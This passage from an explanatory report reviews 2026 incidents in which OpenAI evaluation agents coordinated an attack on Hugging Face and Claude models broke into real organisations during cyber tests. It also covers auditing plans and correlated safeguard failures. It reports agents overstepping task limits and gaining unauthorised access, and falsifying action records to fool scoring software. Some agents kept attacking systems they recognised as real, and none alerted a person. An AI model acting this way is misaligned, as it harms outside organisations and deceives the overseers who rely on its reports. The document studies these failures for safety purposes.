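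*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote. Roughly 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. One of these wrote, "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." But ethical doubts seldom changed what agents did. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which an agent tried to.

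The agents gained nothing from the attack. Many had already worked out an answer that would have passed, but they wrongly believed OpenAI's scoring software would also check how they had found it. Wijk and colleagues think most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. Both motives appear in most of the transcripts the investigators sampled from the attack's busiest period.

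These were the models' choices, but OpenAI's training and test had encouraged them. The company later found in its training records that agents had increasingly probed the limits of their environment during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced this. Unauthorised messages between agents had also become more common. The test made things worse by setting tasks that may have had no solution and giving agents no safe way to give up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

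OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that it uses in its products, to measure the models' full ability. The monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on these evaluations. In a test OpenAI later built, models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. This is strong evidence that scaffolding matters, though it comes from OpenAI, which sells the product. A hundredfold drop also gives less protection than it seems to if customers run agents far more often than OpenAI's evaluators do.

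People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble well before the attack. The timeline below comes mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | What people found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the board or grasp its significance |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to agents using the software service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
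| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of the service | OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the known flaws, and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to its own agents | It stopped the evaluations and informed Hugging Face |

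Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The first was seen more than six weeks before the attack. Seeing a failure after release is therefore useful only once word of it reaches someone who understands it and has the authority to stop the system.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That is plausible, but OpenAI had refined its monitoring with hindsight, so the estimate may be too favourable. An alert would also have achieved little if staff had responded as they did on 27 June.

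### Three break-ins at Anthropic

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 evaluation runs the company reviewed.

In each run, Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Claude was told that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the environments.

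| Model | How it reached a real organisation | What it concluded | What it did then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional target shared its name with a real website | The system was real, though in two runs it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise | Continued in all four runs |
| Mythos 5 (one run) | It published a harmful software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it | The registry was part of a simulation | Continued |
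| Internal research model (one run) | It could not reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 others | Late in the run, that the target was real | Stopped |

Configuration mattered more here than at OpenAI. The models had no isolation to defeat, and their instructions were false and set no limits on where Claude could look. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if it had been told which systems were in scope.

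Supervision also failed. The earliest incidents dated from April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the open connection until the review in July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins either. Anthropic moved quickly once it started the review on 23 July. It identified all three incidents the next day, notified the organisations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July.

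Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI blamed alignment as much as security in its own case. Anthropic's description fits the internal research model best, because that model stopped when it realised its target was real. It fits Opus 4.7 poorly, because better isolation would have prevented the harm but would not have changed the model's willingness to keep attacking a system it had recognised as real. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour in the lengths it went to, which included trying to get money for a phone number so it could register an account.

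The most recent of the three models behaved best, which Anthropic finds encouraging. But each model faced a different scenario, and the two newer ones had one run each, so the difference could easily come from the scenarios.

A smaller check could easily have missed all six runs. If Anthropic had reviewed 10,000 of the 141,006 runs at random, the sample would have had a 64% chance of including none of the six. To calculate how often Claude attacks real organisations when it can, Anthropic would have to count only the runs in which Claude found a real system within reach, rather than all 141,006.

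### Models that misjudge the test

Anthropic's models mistook the real world for a test, which is close to the opposite of the usual worry that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the year on the computers was 2026. When automated scanners began installing the package, it took them to be part of the exercise.

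OpenAI's agents knew they were in an evaluation but were wrong about how it worked. OpenAI calls reasoning about a test in order to score higher *metagaming*. Some agents learned to falsify parts of the record of their actions to try to fool the scoring software. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. Those were all small trials and easy to spot, though the investigators may have missed subtler ones. The agents made little effort to disguise their written reasoning, so the investigators could follow much of what happened.

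These incidents are poor evidence of how often models recognise tests, because nobody set out to measure it. But they show that recent models reason about whether a situation is real and act on their conclusion, which makes both good and bad test results harder to interpret. A model that behaves well may have recognised the test, and a model that breaks into a system may have thought that nobody could be hurt.

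More realistic tests would help with both problems, but they also carry risks. A cyber evaluation with real internet access shows more about how a model would behave in use, but it also puts real organisations within the model's reach. Anthropic has asked the field to discuss how to weigh the benefits of realism against the risks.

Public use might not have exposed any of this behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face. Few customers would have given it an impossible hacking task, switched off its safeguards and put it in contact with hundreds of other agents. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the incidents do not show that ChatGPT and Claude will behave this way in everyday tasks. Likewise, how the models behave in unusual conditions cannot be inferred from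 good behaviour in everyday tasks.

### Who investigates

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. The Hugging Face attack was therefore not unique, but we can't tell from the count how common such events are, because nobody knows how many incidents went unnoticed or how many times agents ran without incident.

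METR wants companies to track incidents systematically, with independent researchers leading or reviewing investigations of the worst ones. The work by Wijk and colleagues, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, is an early example. They took no payment from OpenAI, worked on its premises for six days, and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts. But OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could redact non-public information, and they couldn't run the main model. Their scope also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, and how the behaviour had arisen in training, which are what a developer would most need to know about to prevent a similar attack.

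METR is now investigating Anthropic's incidents, according to Tom's Guide. Both companies have also promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts who examine safety practices from within. Anthropic chose Accenture as its first, and the two already run a joint business group. Evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. All of this remains voluntary, and the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders may see and publish.

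### Catching misalignment early

Some alignment researchers accept that nobody will be able to prove a powerful model safe in time, but think developers can manage without that proof. *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay by Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, compares the task to bowling with barriers over the gutters. A beginner's ball will probably go off course, but the barriers turn it back towards the pins.

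Under Bowman's plan, a developer audits a model several times during training, using many methods, including attempts to provoke bad behaviour and studies of the model's internals. If the developer finds signs of misalignment, it looks for the cause, returns to an earlier stage of training and tries again. Once the model passes, the developer begins to release it and keeps monitoring. If there is a serious warning after release, the developer trains the model further.

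The plan relies on Bowman's explicit claim that some known method would reveal a dangerously misaligned model before it did irreversible harm. He thinks half a dozen good methods should be enough for systems of roughly human ability. To evade them all, a model would have to keep its intentions out of both its written reasoning and the internal activity researchers can detect, and also distinguish real opportunities to do harm from many artificial ones.

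He also acknowledges the danger of repeating the process. Even if the audits catch 95% of misaligned models and never reject a good one, how much a developer should trust the model that finally passes depends on how often training produces a misaligned model.

| Chance that each attempt produces a misaligned model | Average number of attempts before one passes | Chance that the one that passes is misaligned |
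|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 5% |
| 90% | 6.9 | 31% |

A developer that needs seven attempts should therefore worry more than one that needs two, even if the final audits look identical. The table also assumes that the audits work as well on the seventh attempt as on the first. Bowman warns that they may not, because each round of retraining favours models that the audits fail to catch, much as the test for fast reproduction favoured organisms that could recognise it. If the audits caught only half of the misaligned models, the last figure would rise to 82%. He thinks a developer with excellent and varied auditing methods might retrain and audit thousands of times without weakening them much, but a handful of rounds could be too many for a developer with only two or three methods.

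The essay was written before the 2026 incidents and based part of its case on the statement "We have not yet failed badly at alignment." The Hugging Face attack weakens that statement but partly supports the claim about detection. OpenAI's training records contained the signs, and its tools could find them once someone looked. OpenAI lacked the next step, which is to stop and retrain in response to a warning.

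OpenAI has since moved closer to Bowman's plan. It now requires monitors to read its most capable models' reasoning whenever those models use tools during training and evaluation. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training models to report broken tasks and stop safely. The monitors depend on models writing down what they intend, which OpenAI's agents mostly did in July. Training models until the monitors stop raising alerts might only teach the models to write less about their intentions.

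Bowman expects his two main assumptions to start failing once models reason about safety much better than people do. He hopes that by then, well-aligned earlier systems will be able to do much of the safety research. That makes it especially important to catch problems in the earlier systems, because their mistakes could carry over into the safeguards for the next ones.

### Safeguards that fail together

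Bowman's audits are an example of *defence in depth*, in which several safeguards protect against the same failure. Dung and Mai explain in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) why the number of safeguards matters less than whether they fail under the same conditions. If ten safeguards each failed 10% of the time and their failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always failed in the same cases, all ten would fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them would add no protection.

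Real safeguards probably fall somewhere in between, but even a little overlap matters. If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail in 0.1% of cases. If each still fails 10% of the time, but a shared condition defeats all three in 2% of cases and their other failures are independent, all three fail in about 2.05% of cases, roughly 20 times as many. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would lower this only to about 2.00%, so the developer would do better to look for one that the shared condition does not affect.

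Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions in which they might fail. Training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model could fail under nearly all the same conditions. These three are also among the cheapest and easiest to adopt. All but one of the techniques could fail if a model learned something dangerous from its alignment training. The exception is a proposal for an AI that explains and predicts but does not act, which would probably be much less capable than the systems companies now sell.

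Dung and Mai acknowledge that their analysis is theoretical. It does not measure how often any two techniques fail together, and it leaves out monitoring, safety tests and the organisations around a model. Dung and Mai consider these promising additions because they work so differently from training.

The little data available suggests that even quite different safeguards can miss the same cases. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the automated classifier missed 116. At their overall refusal rate, the testers would have caught about 16 of these, but they caught six. The commands that got past the classifier also seem to have been harder for people to recognise.

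One decision can also remove several safeguards at once. OpenAI's products had protective instructions, classifiers and automatic review, but none of these applied in the ExploitGym runs. Counting the company's safeguards would have greatly overstated how well it had protected that evaluation.

Investigators can have the same problem. The records of the Hugging Face attack were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in it. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

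The hospital could easily repeat this mistake by using a second copy of its assistant to check the first, since both copies may misread the same record. Pharmacy software that blocks any drug on the patient's allergy list would be a better check. It can also fail, for example when nobody has entered the allergy, but a badly written summary would not affect it.
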